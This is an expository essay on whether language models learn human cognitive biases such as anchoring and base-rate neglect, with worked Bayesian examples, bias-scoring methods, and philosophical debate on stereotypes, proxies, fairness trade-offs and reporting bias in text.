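# Human-like cognitive biases in learned AI systems: how they are acquired and whether they can be corrected

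## What cognitive biases are and how a model could learn them

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning, such as the rules of probability or the rule that two descriptions of the same option deserve the same answer. Psychologists have documented more than 180 such biases in people, according to Talboy and Fuller (2023) in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote. They pick up a great deal of background knowledge from it, including facts, how common things are, and what people expect and approve of. Researchers disagree about whether models also learn human errors of reasoning from this text, and about how far designers can remove those errors if they do.

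Some people once expected machines to avoid human biases. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists freedom from faulty human reasoning among the advantages that a mind running on a computer might have over people. An upload, which is a copy of a human brain in software, would start with human biases but might edit them out. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that engineers design from scratch "might never have the biases in the first place".

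The argument depends on where human biases come from. In Sotala's account, some are shortcuts that suit a brain with limited computing power. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Sotala also cited a finding that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computing power causes at least some bias. Other biases come from modelling every mind as a human one, and still others from the social advantage of believing convenient things. A machine with plenty of computing power and no evolutionary history of needing allies would lack these causes.

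The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Its ten entries include processor speed and the ease of copying software, but not freedom from cognitive bias. The closest entries are the ease of editing a digital mind and the possibility of giving it special modules for fields such as engineering, where people have to rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition". Sotala did say digital minds could overcome biases, but that this depends to some degree on their being easy to understand and modify.

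People write the text that language models learn from, write the instructions that shape them afterwards, and rate their answers. Language models are therefore not a good example of the kind of AGI that Sotala also thought possible, one with little or no resemblance to the human psyche. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, think it likely that human biases "creep into" the models during training. Talboy and Fuller had already suggested that training text carries irrational reasoning and faulty logic as well as discrimination, and they rejected the presumption that an algorithm is more rational than a person. When they asked ChatGPT-3.5 whether it could reason like a human being, part of its answer was that it had no personal beliefs, biases or emotions that could influence its reasoning as they do people's.

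Argument alone can't settle whether models learn cognitive biases from human writing. That writing contains plenty of bad reasoning, but it also contains statistics textbooks and fifty years of papers explaining these errors, and a model learns from those too. A human-like error in a model also doesn't prove that the model copied it from people, because a system with limited resources may develop the same shortcut independently.

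### Heuristics and the errors they cause

The modern study of these errors starts from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They claimed that people judge probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, quick rules that usually work but fail in predictable ways. They compared this to how we judge distance by sight. The more sharply we see an object, the closer it looks, and this rule is usually sound because distant things do look less sharp. On a hazy day, the same rule makes people overestimate distances.

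One heuristic people use is to start from an initial number and adjust it. They usually adjust too little, so their answers stay too close to the starting number. This bias is called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects whose wheel gave 10, and 45 among those whose wheel gave 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

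Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which subjects heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists and the women in others. For each list, the subjects wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

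In a 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a medical treatment that looks better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate".

Base-rate neglect, the bias that matters most for what follows, is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is in a population (its base rate) when judging a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Half the subjects believed the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed the reverse. Both halves gave essentially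 the same probabilities. One sketch, of a married man of 30 named Dick who was able, motivated and well liked, contained nothing that could distinguish an engineer from a lawyer. Subjects used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, answering 70% or 30%, but they ignored them after reading this uninformative one and put the chance at 50% whichever group Dick came from.

### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

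The standard that these subjects violated is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells a reasoner how to combine a base rate with new evidence. In the form that uses odds it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. In the engineer and lawyer experiment, a given sketch has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, and only the starting odds of an engineer differ, at 70 to 30 in the first group and 30 to 70 in the second. The odds that a sketch describes an engineer should therefore be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first group, but the odds the subjects gave hardly differed between the groups.

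The usual teaching example is the cab problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) set out in full in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*. A cab was in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. In a court test under the same conditions, the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

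The starting odds are 0.15 to 0.85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.12 to 0.17, so the probability is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), about 41%. It is easier to see with a hundred cabs. Fifteen are blue, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. Eighty-five are green, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those blue. That makes 29 reports of a blue cab, of which 12 are right. The cab is more likely green than blue despite the witness, because green cabs outnumber blue ones by more than the witness's reliability can make up for. (This assumes that a blue cab and a green cab are equally likely to have such an accident.)

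The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's reliability. People can use a base rate, since almost all of them answer 15% when the experimenter leaves out the witness. They are also more willing to use it when it sounds like a cause. In another version, the two companies are the same size but green cabs have 85% of the accidents, and the median answer falls to 60%, though the correct answer is still 41%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people may infer from this wording that green cabs have worse drivers, and that they can apply this inference to a single case.

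Expertise does not reliably protect people from cognitive biases. The same report describes a study in which 60 doctors and senior medical students at Harvard Medical School estimated the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease is ill. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Almost half answered 95%, and 11 gave the correct answer, about 2%. Testing 1,000 people would produce about one true positive and 50 false ones.

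Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that researchers still disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. People also make a roughly opposite error, called conservatism, in which they move too little from their starting belief when the evidence is good. Shavit adds that discussions of base-rate neglect usually leave out a second frequency in Bayes' rule, which is how common the evidence itself is (the 29% in the cab problem). A learner that counts how often a cue and an outcome occur together, without dividing by how often the cue occurs, will overrate common cues. Experiments since around 1980 have found people doing this. Shavit's proposal that the two failures can vary independently has not yet been tested, but the arithmetic behind it follows from Bayes' rule and applies to anything that learns by counting.

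### Three senses of "bias"

Authors in this field use "bias" to mean quite different things. An inductive bias is any assumption that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. A learner that sees 2, 4, 6 and predicts 8 has an inductive bias, because infinitely many other rules also produce those three numbers. Such a bias is not a defect. Sotala, drawing on work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, notes that a system without suitable predispositions would be "lost in the sea of possibilities".

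A cognitive bias is an error by some standard, though researchers dispute which standard to apply. It differs from social prejudice, which means treating or describing people unfairly because of the group they belong to. Talboy and Fuller complained that people checking AI systems had looked almost entirely for prejudice, such as by sex or ethnicity, and had ignored errors of reasoning. Researchers have since blurred this distinction. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) offers "cognitive bias" interventions for language models, but they target stereotyped responses. One technique is to have the model imagine a person who contradicts the stereotype. Malberg and colleagues count stereotyping as one of their 30 cognitive biases.

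Stereotypes are easily confused with errors of reasoning because a single judgment can involve both. In another example from the 1974 paper, a neighbour describes a man named Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail, and people judge whether he is more likely a farmer, salesman, airline pilot, librarian or physician. They rank the jobs by how well Steve matches the stereotype of each, which puts librarian high. The reasoning error, which is separate from the stereotype, is forgetting that there are far more farmers than librarians.

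People can disagree about the right answer even in this simple case. When Talboy and Fuller gave the problem to three chatbots, all three chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller marked this wrong because, in their view, all five jobs are equally likely without further information. Tversky and Kahneman gave a better reason, which is that anyone who knows roughly how many farmers there are should use that knowledge. A language model has read enough to know it.

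In the cab problem, people err by ignoring how common each colour of cab is. But judging a person by what is common in their group is often what critics mean by prejudice. Training a model to give more weight to frequencies could therefore reduce the kind of error seen in the cab problem but make the model more prejudiced.

### How developers train a language model

Developers build these systems in stages, and human error could enter at each. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It does better the more closely it matches what people wrote, whether or not they were right. If writers who have just mentioned a high number tend to give a high estimate next, a model that learns this tendency will predict their text better than one that does not.

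After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, on instructions paired with good responses, or on people's ratings of its answers, which shapes how it responds to users. The people who write the examples may reason badly, and raters may prefer answers that share their own mistakes. Fine-tuning may also add little and mainly bring out tendencies the model learned in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these possibilities apart.

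Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Dual-process theories in psychology give a reason to hope that these models will be less biased. They attribute errors such as anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can override. If writing out steps works like deliberation, bias should shrink as the steps get longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, treats this as a prediction to test, and notes that the proven gains from longer reasoning are in tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

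### Scoring a model's bias

Researchers usually test a model for a bias with two prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. In the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues, the model plays a manager who must decide how much of a resource to allocate to one purpose. The control prompt asks which allocation level the manager chooses, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt adds one question before this one. In the version that Itzhak and colleagues quote, that question is "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?"

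Kraishan puts each prompt to the model ten times, numbers the options in order, and calculates a bias score:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and +1, so results from seven-option and eleven-option questions can be compared. The factor k is +1 or −1, depending on which way the bias moves people's answers to that question, so a positive score always means a shift in the same direction as people's.

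Suppose a model's answers average option 6 (an allocation of 50%) without the anchor and 7.6 (66%) with it. With k = +1, the score is 1.6/10, or +0.16. This is close to the average anchoring effect of +0.163 that Kraishan measured across seven models released in 2025 or later.

A negative score means that the irrelevant feature moved the model in the opposite direction from people, which is easy to misread as a good result. On framing, the same seven models averaged −0.336, so the wording swayed them considerably, but in the opposite direction from people. An unbiased model would score near zero, but an average near zero can also result from positive and negative scores that cancel, so Kraishan reports the size of the shift separately from its sign.

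Scores from different papers are not always comparable. The original measure by Malberg and colleagues, in its most common form, divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one. On a seven-option scale, a move from option 1 to option 2 scores 0.5 and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14. Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 for both.

The score measures only how far an irrelevant feature moves the answer, so a model could give the same poor answer to both prompts and still get a perfect score of zero. The score is also valid only if the feature really is irrelevant, and a manager whose colleague asks about 74% might reasonably take the number as a hint. Testing for base-rate neglect requires comparing the model's answer with a calculated one, such as the 41% in the cab problem, rather than only comparing its answers to two wordings.

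## Why a learner needs to know how common things are, and what it risks

A learner that gives base rates their proper weight avoids the usual error in the cab problem, but it may end up judging people by the record of their group. The argument that these go together has five steps:

1. Any finite set of data fits many generalisations, which disagree about new cases.
2. A learner that predicts new cases must therefore favour some of these generalisations over others that fit its data equally well.
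3. Base rates are among the best guides to a new case, especially when there is little evidence about the case itself.
4. In an unequal society, accurate base rates also record the results of injustice.
5. So the sensitivity to base rates that improves a learner's predictions also leads it to reproduce the unjust pattern.

### Why learning needs some bias

The first two steps are the least controversial. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that an algorithm can't generalise to new cases without assumptions that go beyond its data. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), a survey of philosophical theories, sets his argument beside one by the philosopher Louise Antony, who calls the gap between evidence and theory "the largest epistemic challenge facing any finite knower".

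In vision, for example, the eye receives a flat image that many three-dimensional scenes could have produced, and the visual system settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. A disc with a bright top and a dark bottom therefore looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. This assumption works where the sun is overhead, but it misleads us on a printed page, where both discs are flat. A deep-sea creature that got its light from below would need the opposite assumption.

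Johnson, a philosopher, generalises from such cases. On her account, a bias is whatever leads a system to one particular answer when the evidence leaves the question open. It may be useful or harmful, and it "exists anywhere induction does". In the main rival account, Thomas Kelly (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes every bias a fault. To some extent they are defining different things, since Johnson's definition covers every inductive bias and Kelly's fits cognitive biases and prejudice.

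Johnson's definition is practical because it covers systems with no prejudiced beliefs. She imagines three evaluators who reject a woman named Mary from a mathematics programme. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are worse at logic. Ms. O believes in equality but finds Mary somehow unsuitable. MatGPT is a program that learned from the careers of past students. All three go from Mary being a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, but only Mr. T holds a belief that someone could argue him out of.

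The first two steps show that a learner needs some assumption beyond its data, such as that new cases will resemble old ones, but they don't show that it needs the base rates of social groups.

Arithmetic supports the third step. In the cab problem, 85% of the cabs are green, so someone who ignores the witness and always answers "green" will judge 85 of every 100 cabs correctly, while someone who always trusts the witness will judge 80 correctly. Under Bayes' rule, "green" is always the best answer, because even a cab that the witness calls blue is more likely to be green. No other policy is more accurate on this evidence, but always answering "green" misjudges every blue cab.

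### A stereotype that nobody wrote down

Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* uses a very simple program, a nearest-neighbour classifier, to show how a learner can pick up a stereotype from frequencies. To teach it to tell skis from snowboards, a programmer gives it the length, width and correct name of many examples, which it stores as points on a graph. It then places each new object on the graph and gives it the most common name among the five closest stored examples. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the object a snowboard. The programmer has already built in some inductive bias by choosing which features to measure and how many neighbours to count.

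Suppose the same program has to classify people as good or bad with computers, and the only feature it has is age. In the training data, most of the people who are bad with computers are old. The program classifies a new person of 75 as bad with computers because most of the nearest stored examples are. This stereotype comes from the way the examples cluster, since the program only calculates distances and contains no rule about old people. Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit", and she thinks some human biases work in the same way. Someone who sincerely believes that old people are as good with computers as anyone else might still judge each new person by comparison with the people they remember.

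The examples could cluster by age for several reasons. The programmer may have collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were giving lessons to care home residents. Whoever labelled them may have been prejudiced and marked competent old people as incompetent. Better data would fix both problems. But the sample may be accurate, because older people in that society really are worse with computers on average, perhaps as a result of discrimination. Johnson stresses that such a pattern implies nothing about anyone's natural ability. The fourth step of the argument is that more careful sampling would only reproduce the pattern more faithfully.

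Real systems are far more complicated than this one, but word-association measurements show that systems trained on web text can acquire associations in a similar way.

### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, follows a version of the cab problem with a true story. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the club, a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black. The woman clearly did something wrong, but Gendler observes that she doesn't seem to have neglected the base rate.

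Gendler uses cases like this to argue that anyone who lives in a society structured by race and rejects its racial stereotypes faces a dilemma. They can either fail to learn how traits and roles vary between groups and make worse predictions, or learn this and have to spend effort controlling associations that come to mind involuntarily. She concludes that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

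Gendler's evidence that controlling such associations takes effort includes a series of experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson. White students talked with either a black or a white experimenter and then did the Stroop task, naming the colour of the ink a word was printed in while ignoring the colour the word spelled. On average, they did worse after talking with a black experimenter. The drop was larger among students who, in an earlier test, had more readily associated black people with negative words. Gendler thinks these students had tired themselves out by suppressing associations they disapproved of.

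This part of the dilemma doesn't apply directly to machines, though the part about accuracy applies fully. A program doesn't get tired from suppressing an association. The work falls instead on developers, who have to find the associations and limit what the system does with them.

The Cosmos Club story supports the dilemma less than it first appears to. Franklin told the woman that all the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he was wearing a suit. Gendler suggests that the base rate may have been high enough to outweigh the suit, but this is unlikely. Suppose there were 50 black attendants for every black member, and an attendant was out of uniform one time in 1,000. The chance that a black man in a suit was an attendant would then be about 5% (odds of 50 × 0.001 to 1). The woman gave the base rate far too much weight compared with the evidence in front of her.

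Gendler also expects her readers to guess that Franklin was black before she mentions it, partly because he wrote a book called *From Slavery to Freedom*. She then notes in a footnote that most books on American slavery are by authors who are not black. A reader who guessed from the title was right, but relied on a stereotype and may well have mistaken it for a base rate.

### Do stereotypes work as base rates?

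In *Stereotyping*, Puddifoot's reply to Gendler centres on this confusion. She argues that applying a stereotype makes a judgement more accurate only if the stereotype matches the true statistics, it is relevant to the question, and the person judging balances it properly against what they know about the individual. People often fail to meet these conditions when they associate black Americans with crime. In one survey, when respondents closed their eyes and pictured a drug user, 95% pictured a black person, though black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate. The stereotype matches the pattern of arrests but gives the wrong answer about drug use. Stereotypes also come to mind when they are irrelevant. In one experiment, people criticised by a black doctor became more likely to stereotype black people negatively.

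Puddifoot argues in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias* (2017) that even an accurate stereotype can do damage, because it changes what people notice and remember. In a 1976 experiment, 75% of participants who watched a black man shove a white man judged the shove violent, compared with 17% of those who watched a white man shove a black man. In another experiment, people who watched the same footage of a woman were more likely to remember her glasses if they thought she was a librarian, and her beer if they thought she was a waitress.

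A learner can misapply Bayes' rule by counting the base rate twice. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that a person has a trait, and the person then does something ambiguous that people with and without the trait do equally often. The odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An observer who reads the act as a sign of the trait because of the stereotype, and then treats it as new evidence, may multiply the odds by three again and arrive at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

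Puddifoot accepts that a stereotype can help when someone has no other information, such as when guessing whether a randomly chosen woman is a scientist. She thinks such cases are rare, because we usually have some information about the individual, and the stereotype distorts it.

This is a good reply for ordinary people, who would often judge more accurately if they stereotyped less. It doesn't refute Gendler's claim about a perfectly rational decision maker, who would make none of these mistakes. It also covers only some of the things that could go wrong in a machine. Wounded pride and forgotten details, such as the glasses, don't affect a nearest-neighbour program. But if its training data record arrests, it will learn to predict arrests, and a user who takes its output as a prediction of drug use will make the same error as the survey respondents.

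### Can a learner know a base rate without using it?

Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, objects that Gendler has left out an option. He thinks the harm comes from how easily stereotypes come to mind, not from simply knowing them. People need this knowledge to recognise, for example, that an employer rejected a candidate because of a stereotype. The aim should be for the knowledge to come to mind when it is relevant and not otherwise.

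He cites evidence that people can learn to do this. In some experiments, participants see pictures of men holding either a gun or a phone and must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Many are quicker to shoot unarmed black men than unarmed white men. In a 2010 study, this bias fell significantly among participants who first made the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!" The plan directed their attention to the object in the man's hand, the only relevant detail. Similarly, a language model could in principle state correctly what share of nurses are men without assuming the sex of a nurse in a story.

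The shooting task is an easy case for Madva because race was irrelevant to it. Gendler relies on a harder one, an experiment from 2000 by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which the base rate did matter. Participants read about an insurance executive setting prices for home insurance. In three towns, 10% of houses suffered fire or break-in damage each year, and in three others fewer than 1% did. Participants who read only this tended to say that the executive should charge more in the riskier towns. When others also read that the riskier towns were 85% black and the safer ones 85% white, they tended to insist on equal prices, especially if they were liberal. Gendler calls this a kind of "epistemic self-censorship".

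Madva points out that nobody had told the participants to maximise the company's profit. The liberals objected to a policy that would harm people who were already disadvantaged. They didn't dispute the figures or claim that equal prices would make more money. They may have understood the risk and changed their minds about what the price was for.

Madva seems right about this experiment, since someone can be sure that 10% of the houses will suffer damage and still want to charge everyone the same price. But this only moves the conflict from belief to action. If the prices are equal, either the owners of safer houses pay more than their own risk justifies or the company earns less. Madva claims only that Gendler hasn't produced a clear case in which accuracy and fairness conflict, not that they never do.

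### Can the cost of an error change what one should believe?

In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) make a more radical objection by denying that rationality requires the unwelcome conclusion. In their example, you read about a sound study of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. Later you meet a new neighbour who is about to start work at the local university. Many philosophers would say you should think she is 30% likely to be faculty.

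Under Bayes' rule, the answer also depends on what you believed before you read the study. Babic and Johnson King represent this prior belief as a number of imaginary earlier encounters. Someone who starts with one imaginary faculty member and one imaginary assistant is treating every possible proportion as equally likely. After the study, their estimate is:

(1 + 150) / (2 + 500) = 30.1%

Someone else may think it much worse to mistake a professor for an assistant than to make the opposite mistake. Babic and Johnson King argue that this person may rationally start with a prior worth 300 imaginary faculty and 100 imaginary assistants. Their estimate is:

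(300 + 150) / (400 + 500) = 50%

Both people have followed the rules of probability. Babic and Johnson King add that no legitimate prior would make the estimate exactly equal the observed frequency for every possible result. That would take a prior with no weight, and the probabilities in such a prior don't sum to 1.

The point about exact equality matters little in practice, since the first person's legitimate prior gave 30.1%. The argument about harm is more interesting, but its effect shrinks as the evidence grows. With 5,000 women in the study, the second person's estimate would have been 33%, and with 50,000 it would have been 30.4%. Babic and Johnson King accept that their careful reasoner still reaches the unwelcome conclusion, but more slowly than other people. A model trained on a very large amount of text will often have seen so many examples that its starting point hardly matters,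 though it may matter a good deal for small groups that rarely appear in the text.

A reasoner can also wait to weigh the harm of different errors until it decides how to act. Babic and Johnson King compare their reasoner to a weather forecaster who worries more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm. But that forecaster can report a 5% chance of a tornado and still sound the alarm, because a 5% chance is enough to justify one. The forecast then stays useful to people for whom those errors matter differently. Similarly, someone who thinks their neighbour is 30% likely to be a professor can ask her what she does. Babic and Johnson King's argument works best where evidence is scarce, because every starting point there is a choice, and they are right that the supposedly neutral one has no special authority.

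### The Proxy Problem

None of these replies helps a programmer decide what to do with a system that has already learned from accurate data about an unequal society. Johnson explains why the obvious remedy, deleting the sensitive information, often fails. Even if a program that decides on mortgages never receives an applicant's race, other features, such as postcodes, correlate with race and can stand in for it. A program that selects whatever best predicts the outcome will then use these proxies. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem.

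A worked case shows how little the deletion may achieve. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 30% of A and 10% of B fail to repay their loans. A city has two neighbourhoods, and 90% of group A live in the north and 90% of group B in the south. Assume that neighbourhood has no further effect, so that a member of A is equally likely to default in either place, and so is a member of B. A lender deletes the group label and predicts defaults from neighbourhood alone:

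north: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%

south: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

The gap between the predictions is 20 percentage points with the label and still 16 without it. If neighbourhood matches group a fraction m of the time, removing the label multiplies the gap by 2m − 1. At 70% the gap would fall to 8 points, and at 50% it would disappear, because neighbourhood would carry no information about group.

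Knowing more about each applicant makes the problem worse. Suppose the lender also knows which shop each applicant uses, that the shop matches their group 90% of the time, and that shop and address are independent within each group. The two clues agree for 82% of applicants, and the predictions for them are 29.8% or 10.2%, depending on which group the clues indicate. These are almost the same predictions the lender would make with the group label it deleted.

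The deletion also creates new errors. If the lender refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 25%, it will refuse everyone in the north, including the members of group B who live there, 90% of whom would have repaid.

People use proxies too. Johnson imagines a fourth evaluator of Mary's application, who hides all information about gender and looks only at standardised test scores. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, this evaluator will still reject women at a higher rate than men.

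A programmer could remove the proxies as well, or add training examples that break the correlation. For instance, Johnson suggests adding more examples of presidents in feminine dress, to stop a program from treating such dress as a sign that someone is unsuitable to be president. But she warns that in a society with a history of oppression, the best available predictors are often proxies for group membership, so a program that stops using them may become less accurate.

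The size of that loss depends on how one measures accuracy. One common measure, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. In the loan example it is 0.150 with the group label, 0.154 with neighbourhood alone, and 0.160 if the lender knows neither and gives everyone the average risk of 20%. If the lender only has to say whether each person is more likely to default or to repay, it loses no accuracy, because the best answer is "repay" for everyone in all three cases.

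### Standards of fairness that conflict

The lender might accept some loss of accuracy if the result were fair, but there is more than one reasonable standard of fairness. Johnson cites a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) that three of them usually conflict. One is calibration, which means that about 30% of the people in each group who get a risk score of 30% should default. The other two are that people who default should have the same average score in both groups, and that people who repay should too. A scoring system can meet all three standards only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

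The loan example shows why. Let x be the average score of people who default and y the average score of people who repay, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. In a group with default rate p, the average score of all members is px + (1 − p)y. If the scores are calibrated, this average must equal p. With the two default rates, that gives:

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means everyone who will default must score 100% and everyone who will repay must score zero. A lender who can't predict defaults perfectly has to give up at least one of the standards.

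| What the lender uses | Predicted risk | Squared error | Calibrated in each group? | Equal average scores for defaulters, and for repayers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group label | 30% or 10% | 0.150 | Yes | No |
| Neighbourhood only | 28% or 12% | 0.154 | No | No |
| Neither | 20% for everyone | 0.160 | No | Yes |

In this case, deleting the label but keeping the proxy fails every standard. Using the label keeps the scores calibrated, and using neither the label nor the proxy equalises the average scores.

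The conflict matters in practice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program used across the United States to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The program did not receive defendants' race as an input, but ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white ones. The proof applies to any imperfect predictor, so a human judge estimating the same risks would face the same choice between standards.

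Johnson concludes that "there are no purely algorithmic solutions" to algorithmic bias. If a solution has to meet every reasonable standard at once, the proof supports her. But changes to the algorithm can still help. In the loan example, the lender could improve on the neighbourhood predictor in either of two directions by changing which inputs the program uses. Better evidence about individual applicants would also help, since the conflict comes from both imperfect prediction and unequal base rates. Johnson herself mentions letting a program use race openly to offset the effect of proxies. A lender who has deleted the group label can't do this or check whether its scores are calibrated in each group.

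An algorithm can't choose between the standards, because the choice depends on what the scores are for and whom the errors harm. Someone also has to decide what the program should predict. Johnson gives the example of a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and ranks candidates by their publications. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of published papers, so this apparently neutral measure puts them at a disadvantage. The department could call its ranking accurate if it wanted to hire people who publish a lot, but if it wants good philosophers, it first has to decide how well publications measure how good a philosopher is.

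## How frequencies in text differ from frequencies in the world

In Gendler's dilemma, the learner has accurate base rates. A language model can't count cabs or loan defaults itself, so it learns how common things are mostly from what people write, and people write about some things far more readily than others. Its expectations can therefore be wrong even when its reasoning is sound.

### Prejudices and job statistics from the same text

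The best-known early evidence comes from word embeddings, which many language programs relied on before large language models. An embedding represents each word as a vector with several hundred dimensions, based on the words that appear near it in text. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two words is measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

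Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, examined a widely used embedding built from 840 billion words of web text. To find out whether a word w is closer to one set of words, A, than to another set, B, they calculated:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine between w and the words in A) − (mean cosine between w and the words in B)

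If A contains pleasant words such as "love" and "sunrise", and B contains unpleasant ones such as "filth" and "vomit", a positive score means w is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, they subtracted one group's average score from the other's and divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The largest possible result is 2.

The word lists came from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. People pair flowers with pleasant words more quickly than they pair insects with them, and in the embedding flowers were also closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. The same calculation gave 1.41 for European American names being closer to pleasant words than African American names, and 1.81 for the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family.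 These effect sizes can't be compared with those from the human test because they depend on variation among words rather than among people.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then applied a version of the measure to 50 occupations, with female words as A and male words as B. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US government statistics. One method had recovered both a prejudice about names and a fact about who works as a nurse or a carpenter, and nothing in the numbers shows which is which. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that only its harmful consequences distinguish a prejudice from other learned associations, so a purely algorithmic method can't eliminate it. Johnson later reached a similar conclusion by a different route. (The journal *Science* published a revised version in 2017, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, as *Semantics derived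 automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The new title leaves out "necessarily".)

A correlation of 0.90 means that the embedding put the occupations in nearly the right order, but its percentages could still be wrong. If web text made every occupation look twice as far from the average as it really is, the correlation would be the same. Detecting that kind of exaggeration requires comparing counts in text with counts of real events.

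### What writers leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often text mentions things with how often they happen, and calls the mismatch "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed". "Inhaled" appears almost six times as often as "exhaled", though people must do both equally often. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time".

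They explain this partly by a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody mentions "the man with two legs", because the listener assumes it, but people do mention a man with one leg. Writers also prefer subjects that interest readers, whether or not they are common. The distortion can be enormous, as the figures for crashes show:

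| Vehicle | Crashes in the US in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the web text also covers other years and countries. But someone who judged by the mentions would think there was one plane crash for every three car crashes, when the real figure was one for every 52,000. People who rely on availability make a similar mistake when a vivid example comes easily to mind. A model that learned from these counts would make it because of what people chose to write about.

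The relation between text and world has the same form as Bayes' rule:

odds in text = odds in the world × (rate at which people report A / rate at which people report B)

Bananas are the standard example. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of books, or about 4.3 times as frequent. If there are really nine yellow bananas for every green one, writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green.

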